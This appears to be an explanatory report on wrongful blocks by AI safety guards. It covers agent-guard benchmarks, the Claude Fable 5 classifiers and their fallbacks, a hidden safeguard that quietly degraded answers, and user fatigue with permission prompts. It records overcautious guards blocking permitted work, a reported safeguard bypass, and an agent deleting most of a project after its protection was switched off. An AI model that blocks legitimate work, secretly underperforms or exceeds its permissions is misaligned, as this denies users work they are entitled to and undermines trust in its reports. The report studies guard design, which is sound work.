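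*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to agents that do chores in a simulated house. It compares six guards with no guard on 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous ones. For the safe tasks, it measures the false-positive rate and the completion rate separately. The two can differ partly because some guards end the task when they flag a problem, while others report the problem to the agent so that it can make a new plan. A new plan may save the task, but it takes time and may still be unsafe. None of the six guards was best on protection, usability and speed together.

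In tests on dangerous tasks, RoboGuard, which checks the agent's plan against safety rules, intervened in only 18% of attacks. Yet 24% of attacks ended in harm with the guard, compared with 48% without one. The interventions can't explain the whole drop of 24 percentage points, so chance or some other difference between the runs must have contributed. These factors can also affect results on benign tasks, so a change in the completion rate is only an estimate of the blocks' effect.

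### TACT-Bench: blocks that delay a task and blocks that end it

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two guards on customer-service agents for a fictional shop. The agents had a written company policy and 33 tools for jobs such as paying refunds and sending password-reset links. The researchers wrote 23 benign requests and made eight more versions of each by changing the names, orders and account details, for a total of 207 tasks. Each of six models attempted every task as the agent, so each guard faced 1,242 benign episodes. Another model played the customer. The agent succeeded only if it left the shop's database in the right state, used no tool forbidden for that task and didn't hand the customer over to a human.

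Tool-Guard applies fixed rules to the details of a call and the shop's records, but has no access to the conversation. Policy-Guard is a language model that also reads the conversation and applies a checklist for each tool. Both check only calls that would change something. After a block, the agent receives the reason and a suggested next step, and can continue.

| | No guard | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
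|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tasks completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Benign episodes with any block | – | 32 (2.6%) | 307 (24.7%) |
| Benign episodes in which the guard never approved an authorised call | – | 0 | 101 (8.1%) |
| Attacks that led to a forbidden or unauthorised action | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |

An authorised call is one that matches the correct steps the researchers marked for the task. In 206 of the 307 episodes that Policy-Guard interrupted, it either blocked a call the agent shouldn't have made or later approved the call it had blocked. In the other 101, it blocked an authorised call and never approved it, and the agent failed in 100 of them.

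These 100 failures more than account for the harm that Policy-Guard did to benign tasks, since total failures rose by 83, from 91 without a guard to 174 with it. Outside the 101 episodes, the agents failed in 74 of 1,141, or 6.5%, compared with 7.3% of all episodes without a guard. Blocks that the guard later lifted therefore seem to have caused few failures, although some may be offset by tasks that succeeded only because of the guard. The share of episodes with any block was nearly four times the drop in the task completion rate, while the share with a permanent block was only slightly larger than that drop.

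Tool-Guard's 32 blocks in benign episodes were all correct. In 31 of them, the agent had tried to use a tool that the task forbade, for example by paying a valid refund as store credit that nobody had approved. The agent could still take the right step after being blocked, which helps explain why more tasks succeeded with Tool-Guard than without it. Counting every block in a benign task as a false positive would have wrongly added 32 errors to Tool-Guard's total.

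That perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues ran the correct calls for these 23 requests through Tool-Guard's rules before the experiment and confirmed that none would be blocked. A real shop's customers would ask for things that nobody had checked in advance.

Interrupting fewer benign tasks doesn't necessarily let many more of them succeed. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, Policy-Guard interrupted 32 benign episodes with its checklist and only 10 without it, but all 10 of those failed. Average success on the benign tasks was 84.8% with the checklist, 86.9% without it, and 92.6% with no guard at all. Many of the extra blocks with the checklist were probably for a missing step, such as a confirmation, that the agent could then complete.

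### Why Policy-Guard blocked authorised calls

Hashemi Rad and colleagues sorted 374 of Policy-Guard's blocks in benign episodes. Of these, 52 stopped calls that were not authorised, 175 stopped authorised calls that later went through, and 147 stopped authorised calls that never went through. The 175 delayed calls are hard to classify. If company policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a refund, the guard is right to block the refund until the customer confirms, even if the customer already wanted it. The share of blocks that were wrongful is 39% if none of these delays count as wrongful and 86% if all of them do.

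The blocks were concentrated on a few sensitive tools: those for crediting loyalty points, returning orders, sending password-reset links, refunding customers without a return and opening account-recovery tickets. These tools were also among those that attackers in the benchmark exploited most successfully. Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the guard treats the tools themselves as suspect and so blocks their legitimate uses too.

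The checklist is another possible explanation. Sensitive tools tend to have more requirements, and the guard can misjudge each one. If it wrongly judged each requirement unmet 2% of the time, independently of the others, it would block about 10% of correct calls to a tool with five requirements. Policy-Guard also treats a step as missing unless the record shows that it took place.

In one benign episode, a customer wanted a refund that the shop's back office had already approved. The agent identified her, found the approval on her account, read the details back and got a clear yes. Policy-Guard registered the approval but blocked the refund for lack of proof that anyone had reviewed the claim. Under the shop's policy, the approval itself was the record of that review. The guard blocked the refund three times, and the agent eventually passed the customer to a human. Further effort by the agent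 was unlikely to help, since the guard already had the evidence it required.

Blocks like these can lead an agent to give up on a benign task. In a harder version of the benchmark, each customer made a benign request and then attempted an unrelated attack. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.8 handed over to a human before finishing the benign request in 1 of 353 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2. With Policy-Guard, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 19 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 29.

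Policy-Guard interrupted 40.6% of benign episodes when GPT-OSS-120B was the agent and 15.5% when Claude Opus 4.8 was. The guard always used the same family of model as the agent, so the better agent also came with a better guard. The lower rate could come from the agent, the guard or both.

### LeanGuard: a guard that could not approve changes

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard with rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that the guard allows a call only if the written policy permits it. The proof doesn't show that the policy permits everything users legitimately need. The guard blocks a call when evidence is missing or when it can't determine what the call would do.

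The tests used five Qwen models on DTap, a platform of simulated business applications. The table shows six of the seven kinds of work tested. A direct attack gives the agent malicious instructions outright instead of hiding them in material it reads.

| Type of work | Benign tasks completed: no guard | With LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded: no guard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
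| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Computer files | 22.2% | 3.0% | not tested | not tested |
| All six | 60.2% | 24.3% | 59.9% | 2.5% |

The losses occurred because LeanGuard's permissions in this test let the agent read public data and the customer's own records but not change anything, and nobody could grant permission for changes during a task. For example, the agent could look up flights but couldn't book one.

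Across the six types of work, 926 benign cases succeeded without the guard and failed with it. In 810 of them, the first call that LeanGuard stopped was a change for which it had no authority or approval, such as a booking, a trade or an email. In another 103, it stopped a call because it couldn't determine the effect or some other necessary fact. This happened with stock trades at the market price because the agent gave no price for the guard to check. In the last 13, LeanGuard never intervened, so the results differed by chance.

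To the customer, refusing to book a requested flight is a wrongful block. But LeanGuard was enforcing the permissions it had, so the fall from 60.2% to 24.3% measures the effect of forbidding changes, and we can learn little from it about the guard's judgement. The protection figures have the same weakness, because nobody can trick an agent into making a payment if it can't make payments. Sankar and colleagues therefore treat the zeros in the attack column as an upper limit on protection.

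The overall figure also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Telecom tasks rarely required changes, and they accounted for 437 of the 636 successes with LeanGuard. Without them, completion would have fallen from 56% to 10%. A company whose agents mostly answer questions could learn more from the telecom row than from the average.

The table omits medicine, where the set-up wrongly denied patient registration in every benign case. Later steps then failed because there was no patient, and completion fell from 45.9% to 0.3%. This one denial accounted for 992 lost cases, more than all other causes combined. If medicine is included, overall completion falls from 53.1% to 12.5%.

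### LeanGuard when customers could approve changes

LeanGuard reduced task completion much less on τ²-bench, a set of 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecom. Here the policy allowed changes that met its conditions, and a simulated customer could confirm them. Without a guard, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. Completion fell to 68.9% when LeanGuard only told the agent that it had blocked a call, and to 70.9% when it also gave the reason and a hint. The smaller loss could easily be due to chance.

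Explanations also helped agents recover. Agents later completed 48 of 526 denied actions (9%) when the denial came with a reason and a hint, compared with 34 of 620 (5%) when it came with neither. Both rates are far below the recovery rate OpenAI reports for Codex, but many of these actions would never have been allowed. In about a third of denials, for instance, the agent needed a different tool, usually because it had tried to use one that belonged to the customer's own device.

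Completion fell most on retail tasks, from 73.9% to 66.0%, even when the agent was told why its calls were stopped. One possible cause is a rule that allowed only one modification per order, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy. This rule contributed to 158 of the 1,702 stopped calls. Another 72 stops came from faults in the software around the guard, mainly in how it handled the precision of prices.

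A guard can also make tasks fail without making the agent safer. Sankar and colleagues tested a rival system, Progent, on the same 278 tasks, and the completion rate fell from 72.7% to 66.9%. Agents broke the rules in 2.6% of episodes with Progent and 2.0% without a guard, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### From benchmark tasks to real users

The task sets contain fewer distinct tasks than their episode counts suggest. TACT-Bench runs nine versions of each request with six agents, so one misunderstood requirement could make 54 of its 1,242 benign episodes fail. The effect on a shop would depend on how often it received that request, ranging from barely noticeable if the request was rare to far more than 8% of tasks lost if it came in all day.

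Running each task only once adds further uncertainty. On τ²-bench, the largest model seemed to do worse when LeanGuard explained its denials. It solved 43 tasks with bare denials that it failed with explanations, and 30 the other way around. But in 35 of those 43 tasks, the agent in the run with explanations never received a denial, so the explanations can't have caused the failure. The simulated customer had taken the conversation in a different direction. Repeating each task several times would reduce this problem.

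Some failures may also be missing from the DTap results, because Sankar and colleagues left out episodes that they couldn't score. In travel, they left out 2 episodes without a guard and 63 with LeanGuard, most of them because the conversation had become too long for the model. An agent that keeps retrying blocked calls until it reaches that limit has failed its user, but the episode would not count as a failure here.

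The simulated customers in TACT-Bench could confirm an action but couldn't overrule the guard. A Claude Code user can often clear a block by naming the exact action, so some of the 100 failures might have been avoidable in a product that allowed this. On the other hand, although the benchmark counts the 175 blocks that Policy-Guard eventually lifted as harmless delays, some real customers, unlike the simulated ones, would have left before the refund went through.

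Attacks are also probably far more common in the benchmarks than in ordinary use. They make up 153 of the 360 tasks in the main TACT-Bench set, or 43%. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, then in 100,000 conversations Policy-Guard would make about 6,700 benign tasks fail and prevent about 11 forbidden or unauthorised actions, which is roughly 620 failed tasks for each action prevented. That would be absurd if the attacker wanted $130 in store credit, as one of the benchmark's attackers does, but less obviously so if the attacker wanted a password-reset link that would give them control of a customer's account.

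## Claude Fable 5: a model released with classifiers set to over-block

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the general-use version of Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on its output to copy its abilities). Anthropic released it knowing that the classifiers would block many harmless requests. They screen the user's requests and whatever the model reads, not single actions, and a flagged agent session usually continues on a weaker model. Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard against work on rival AI models.

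### What a fallback costs

When a classifier flags a request, Claude reruns it on an Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services, so a coding agent can trigger a switch to Opus by opening a file the user never mentioned. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again.

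In its launch post, Anthropic called a fallback to Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is plausible for a single question, which Opus can often answer well. But Anthropic also claims that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. A fallback therefore reduces performance most in long agent sessions, which are also the most likely to trigger one because the classifiers have more to check.

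*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the model's successor, allows a rough estimate of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. If the safeguards caused the whole gap, they prevented Fable 5.1 from completing about one in 12 of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 could complete. But some of the gap may be due to chance, and Anthropic may have meant to divert some of the lost tasks.

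Developers who build on Anthropic's API have no fallback until they set one up themselves. Until then, a flagged request stops. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, both versions of Fable scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened. Users of Anthropic's apps can also turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

Users may also pay for the mistake. Anthropic charges for the Opus answer at Opus rates, with a credit for reprocessing the conversation. If a biology, distillation or AI-development classifier stopped the request, Anthropic also charges for the blocked request, even if Fable produced no output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but the charge also applies to harmless requests, such as a student's biology question.

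### Why Anthropic chose a wide margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the classifiers over-block. A classifier that blocked only requests that looked harmful would mistakenly let some harmful ones through. Anthropic therefore also blocks requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, and calls this a safety margin. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past them, and if the margin is wide, the attacker gains nothing dangerous.

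For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin "much larger than in any prior launch", partly because it judged that without safeguards the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts, and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The other reason was that refining the biology classifier before launch would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company therefore launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

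Zvi Mowshowitz defends this choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If Anthropic had waited for better classifiers, he argues, users would have had Opus 100% of the time instead of about 5%. This is a good argument for releasing the model early, since someone who would otherwise have had only Opus loses little by falling back to it. It is weaker as an argument for keeping the margin wide afterwards, because once Fable is available, the alternative to a wrongful fallback is an answer from Fable.

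Anthropic increased the margin before reducing it. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By Anthropic's account, the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, which is the kind of breach the margin is meant to allow for. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Agent users probably met more wrongful blocks when access returned on 1 July than at launch, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

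Anthropic's documents differ on whether a deliberate over-block counts as a false positive. *Redeploying Fable 5* counts blocked harmless requests that fall in the margin as false positives. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and says separately that the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses out of caution. Under the System Card's narrower definition, Anthropic could lower its false-positive rate just by deciding that it had meant to block certain uses. Whichever definition Anthropic uses, a user whose harmless request is blocked doesn't get the answer Fable should have given.

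The difference is largest for professionals. Anthropic treats virology, toxicology and drug design as dual-use, meaning the same work can help or harm, and intends to divert much of it. A vaccine researcher may therefore trigger the classifier repeatedly without adding to Anthropic's count of false positives. This helps explain how Anthropic can list biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates while advising professional biologists not to use Fable 5.

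### How often the classifiers fired

According to Anthropic's launch post, less than 5% of sessions on average involve any fallback. The figure covers all the classifiers that visibly divert requests and includes correct fallbacks as well as wrongful ones. Press accounts also give a figure of about 0.05% of queries, which isn't in the launch post. That figure probably covers only the safeguard against work on rival AI models, in which case it isn't evidence that fallbacks in general were rare. The first version of the Fable 5 system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

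Even the 5% may understate how much work was affected. Suppose 95 of 100 sessions contain 10 requests each, and the other five are agent sessions with 200 requests each. If only the five agent sessions fall back to Opus, each halfway through, then 5% of sessions have a fallback but about a quarter of all requests go to Opus.

An average over all users also hides how often the classifiers block people whose work resembles what the classifiers look for. The Register's report *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) quotes Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who complained that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". That conversation contained no project files, and the report doesn't establish what triggered the classifier.

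An informal test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, produced a much higher rate. The tester put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark of academic knowledge, to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, whereas Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
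| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Like auto mode's rates, the 36% depends on the mix tested. High-school biology questions alone would have given 100%. The tester also took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and warned that the result was a snapshot of a classifier that Anthropic could change at any time. All 43 blocks were in fields related to biology, chemistry and medicine, and Anthropic had already announced that Fable 5 would fall back on most biology and chemistry requests. The test shows how broad the policy was in practice, but not how often the classifiers would interrupt a coding agent.

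In these scripted runs, however, a block produced an error instead of an answer from Opus. The tester points out that such an error can stop the whole job when one agent delegates work to others.

### Why the August retraining helped agent users less

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests as the old one, roughly 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 should answer. The share of biology blocks that were wrongful would then be about 85% or more, since some of the remaining fallbacks are surely wrongful too.

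The gain varied widely across products. The table shows how much Anthropic expected total fallbacks to fall in each one. The last column divides this by 85% to estimate what share of fallbacks had been about biology, assuming that biology fallbacks fell by 85% in every product and other fallbacks didn't change.

| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Implied share about biology |
|---|---|---|
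| Claude.ai (chat) | about 67% | 79% |
| Cowork (agent for office work) | about 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | about 17% | 20% |
| API platform | about 7% | 8% |

The retraining targeted questions about symptoms, lab results and homework, which people ask in the chat product but coding agents rarely handle. If the estimate is right, four-fifths of the fallbacks in Claude Code had other causes, presumably mostly cybersecurity, and the 30 June classifier had made those fallbacks more common. On the API, the biology share may be higher than 8%, because more of the biology there could be professional research, which still falls back.

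Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. If the cyber safeguards caused all the non-biology fallbacks, every 100 fallbacks in Claude Code before August would have fallen to about 83 after the biology update and about 35 after Fable 5.1.

Part of that second drop came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was supposed to leave to Opus, so some requests that were correctly blocked under Anthropic's old policy are now allowed. A fall in interventions can reflect a more accurate classifier, a more permissive policy or both, and Anthropic doesn't report the two effects separately. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 are still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the stronger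 model.

### The safeguard users couldn't see

Anthropic originally did not tell users when the safeguard against work on rival AI models was triggered. If a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, for instance by building the systems that train them, Anthropic would make Fable 5's help less effective rather than have the model refuse or fall back. It would do this by altering the prompt, the model's internal signals or a small part of its weights.

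According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, and making it robust enough to withstand that takes time. A hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, which Anthropic believed would let it ship quickly with "very few false positives".

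Researchers objected at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy around them, would hinder academic research. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as those about biology or cybersecurity did. A spokesperson warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

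Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim that the hidden version made few mistakes. A count based on complaints includes only the wrongful blocks that users notice and report. If a safeguard makes answers worse without telling users, they will blame the model or their own instructions, and the count will stay near zero however often the safeguard errs. Making the safeguard visible can therefore raise the count even if the safeguard makes fewer mistakes. Suppose 1,000 hidden wrongful blocks produce no complaints. If Anthropic halves the number and makes the blocks visible, and one in 50 affected users complains, the count rises from zero to 10.

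Hidden blocks also distort other measurements. A company comparing two coding models would record the degraded answers as poor work by Fable 5, and a user who spent a day debugging a deliberately weakened answer would have no reason to record it as time lost to the safeguard. A few customers could have been badly affected, since Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected, or fewer if they were unusually heavy users.

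Visible fallbacks also distort comparisons, but evaluators can identify them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

### Flagging a request or a whole account

OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026 and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors diverted suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2 and could affect a whole account. To regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex, users had to join a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which required individuals to verify their identity.

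Wrongly rerouting an account does far more harm than wrongly rerouting a single request. Suppose a developer sends 200 requests a day and the monitors wrongly flag one in 1,000. If OpenAI reroutes only the flagged requests, the developer gets a weaker answer about once every five days. If a single flag reroutes the whole account, after the first mistake the developer gets 200 weaker answers a day, most of them to requests that have nothing to do with security. OpenAI expected the checks to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that portion could include all the traffic of a few people.

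OpenAI acknowledged that Trusted Access wouldn't suit everyone and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. But a check that ignores an account's history can miss a danger split across harmless-looking requests. Account history can also prevent wrongful blocks. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the things Anthropic uses to make its safeguards block fewer legitimate requests.

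### Did users leave?

The classifiers annoyed users, who filed many bug reports about them on Claude Code's public issue tracker. Gizmodo quotes a Reddit user who called Fable 5 "Completely unusable right now" within hours of its release. Mowshowitz, however, had triggered the classifiers only when he asked Fable about its own system card. The bug reports, the Gizmodo article and Anthropic's posts on the safeguards don't measure how many people cancelled a subscription or moved to a competitor. Complaints are a poor measure of those losses, since some people complain but stay and others leave without complaining.

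Total cancellations in June would not show whether the blocks drove customers away, because customers could have left for other reasons. Three days after the launch, the export controls cut off every user's access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Customers also objected to its price and to a new rule that Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days.

A better measure would track individual users after a wrongful fallback, as a card issuer can track customers after a refused payment. Anthropic could compare their use of Claude over the next month with that of people who did similar work and had no fallback. It would also need to count users who choose Opus from the start to avoid interruptions. Cancellation figures would miss these users, even though they would have given up the stronger model for all their work, including work the classifiers would never have flagged.

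## Permission prompts: users who switch the safeguard off

A permission prompt stops an agent until the user approves or refuses its next action. If the action is harmless and the user wants it, the prompt is a wrongful block that lasts until the user answers. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, and many have told the agent to ask less often or not at all. Anthropic and OpenAI both blame the prompts for this. Some evidence supports this explanation, but most of it is correlational.

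### What a prompt costs

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked for permission by default before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, timed people as they answered prompts. The 34 participants who had to approve every action of a simulated assistant spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, 100 prompts would take about 13 minutes. Developers who click without reading are faster, but they still need time to get back to the work the prompt interrupted.

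The agent loses far more time if the user is away, and in a script there may be nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a scripted run with no permission mode set denies every call that needs approval, unless the developer has set up another way to approve it. Such a run would block a command that a user at the desk could have approved in 8 seconds.

### How users avoid prompts

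In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how Claude Code's users deal with prompts.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users approve | 61% |
| Active command-line users who have written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |

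An allow-rule lets the agent run any matching command without asking. A rule for one test command removes little protection, but many users have much broader rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have nearly as broad rules, such as one for all Python commands. If these are shares of all active command-line users, almost everyone with a rule has effectively switched off the check, but if they are shares of only the users with a rule, about a quarter of all users have done so. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

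The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence that users have abandoned the safeguard. The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and people who always work in bypass mode. The 25% is a share of sessions, not users, so a minority of heavy users could account for most of them. Some of those sessions may run in isolated environments, the only place where Anthropic considers bypass mode appropriate.

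Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits among Codex users. Frustrated users switch to Full Access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. The users who had exempted every Python command worked at OpenAI, so ignorance of the risks probably isn't the main explanation. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many users moved to Full Access.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, points out that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. A user who chooses the option to get past one harmless prompt may not notice that it also removes the check on every later command that matches the rule.

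*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The researchers collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and judged that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. People who switch off a check and come to no harm rarely report it, so the collection can't show how risky it is to switch one off.

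### What a 97% approval rate means

An approval rate this high could mean that many users approve by reflex, as Anthropic argues, or that users are careful and nearly every command is harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and users wanted all the others, perfect reviewers would approve 99.9% of prompts. Actual users approve a smaller share, presumably because the agent sometimes proposes something useless or mistaken.

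The lower approval rate for plans also does not show that users read plans more carefully. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it to change only one of them. Once the user has corrected the plan, there is less to object to in each step.

The approval rate has also risen, from 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure cited by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber to 97%, so the share of prompts that users refuse has fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the most careful users may have moved to auto mode. To measure users' attention, someone has to show them a command that they should refuse.

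### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including all but six of those the testers refused. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943.

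The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have approved so many requests. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

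Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains few of the mistakes. If all the testers had refused dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and still approved about 874. Most of those who approved did so for some other reason. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test project.

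The last possibility is a serious limitation, because the testers had no stake in the code. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) reviewed earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings and found signs that laboratories make people careless. In one experiment with 57 people, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue.

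Developers working on their own code would therefore probably stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to stop more than six times that share to match the classifier. In the bank experiment, the share who stopped was only about a third higher among people using their own login details than among all participants.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The classifier probably did better because the test commands were obviously dangerous. Ji and colleagues tested an earlier version with ambiguous requests, and it blocked only about 30% of the dangerous actions it judged. Willison (2026), an independent commentator on AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant confirmation but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

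Anthropic also reviewed sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those in one mode may have been doing different work from those in the other. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, which would lower that mode's rate without making it safer.

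Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, but Yan's experiment gives a rough idea of how often people wrongly block actions. Participants who reviewed every action refused about 6% of the actions their assigned task required. This is much higher than the 0.4% Anthropic reported for its classifier, although Yan's participants weren't developers and were reviewing actions like sending messages and booking a ride.

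### Do frequent prompts make people less careful?

Yan also tested whether people review more carefully when they see fewer prompts. The assistant's 18 actions included seven that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed all 18. For another group, a model approved eight routine actions and people reviewed the other 10, including all seven unrequested ones. The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and the second blocked 53.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer prompts therefore didn't noticeably improve scrutiny, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

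Browser warnings offer a much larger sample. Akhawe and Felt recorded 25.4 million of them in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. Users continued past 9% to 23% of the warnings about malware and phishing, which were almost always right. They continued past 33.0% of Firefox's warnings about a site's security certificate and 70.2% of Chrome's. Certificate warnings are often wrong, because a badly configured server can trigger them as easily as an attack. Users therefore heeded the warnings that were usually right more often.

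Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings at twice the rate of Firefox users, and false positives can't easily explain the difference. Continuing past a warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Firefox also remembered the user's decision by default, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Someone who visited a misconfigured office website 20 times, continuing past every warning, would add one clickthrough to Firefox's count or 20 to Chrome's, so part of the difference may come from how clickthroughs were counted.

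Akhawe and Felt also found evidence that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports their advice to limit the number of warnings. They were less certain what explained Chrome's 70.2%. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013) quotes them as saying that users were either ignoring valid warnings or being annoyed by invalid ones.

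For agents, showing fewer prompts may not be enough to restore attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that agent approvals share the problems of older permission screens and add a new one, because the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. A request to run a project's setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. If reading a prompt carefully doesn't help, users can reasonably skip it to save time. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports.

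Still, if frequent prompts do reduce attention, asking about everything could be less safe than asking selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, not with human subjects. Suppose, using rates from Anthropic's tester study, that users stop 5% of dangerous commands when the agent asks about everything, but 17% of those it asks about when it asks selectively. Asking selectively then stops more dangerous commands overall if the agent asks about more than roughly 29% of them, because 17% of 29% is about 5%.

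### Do frequent prompts make people switch the check off?

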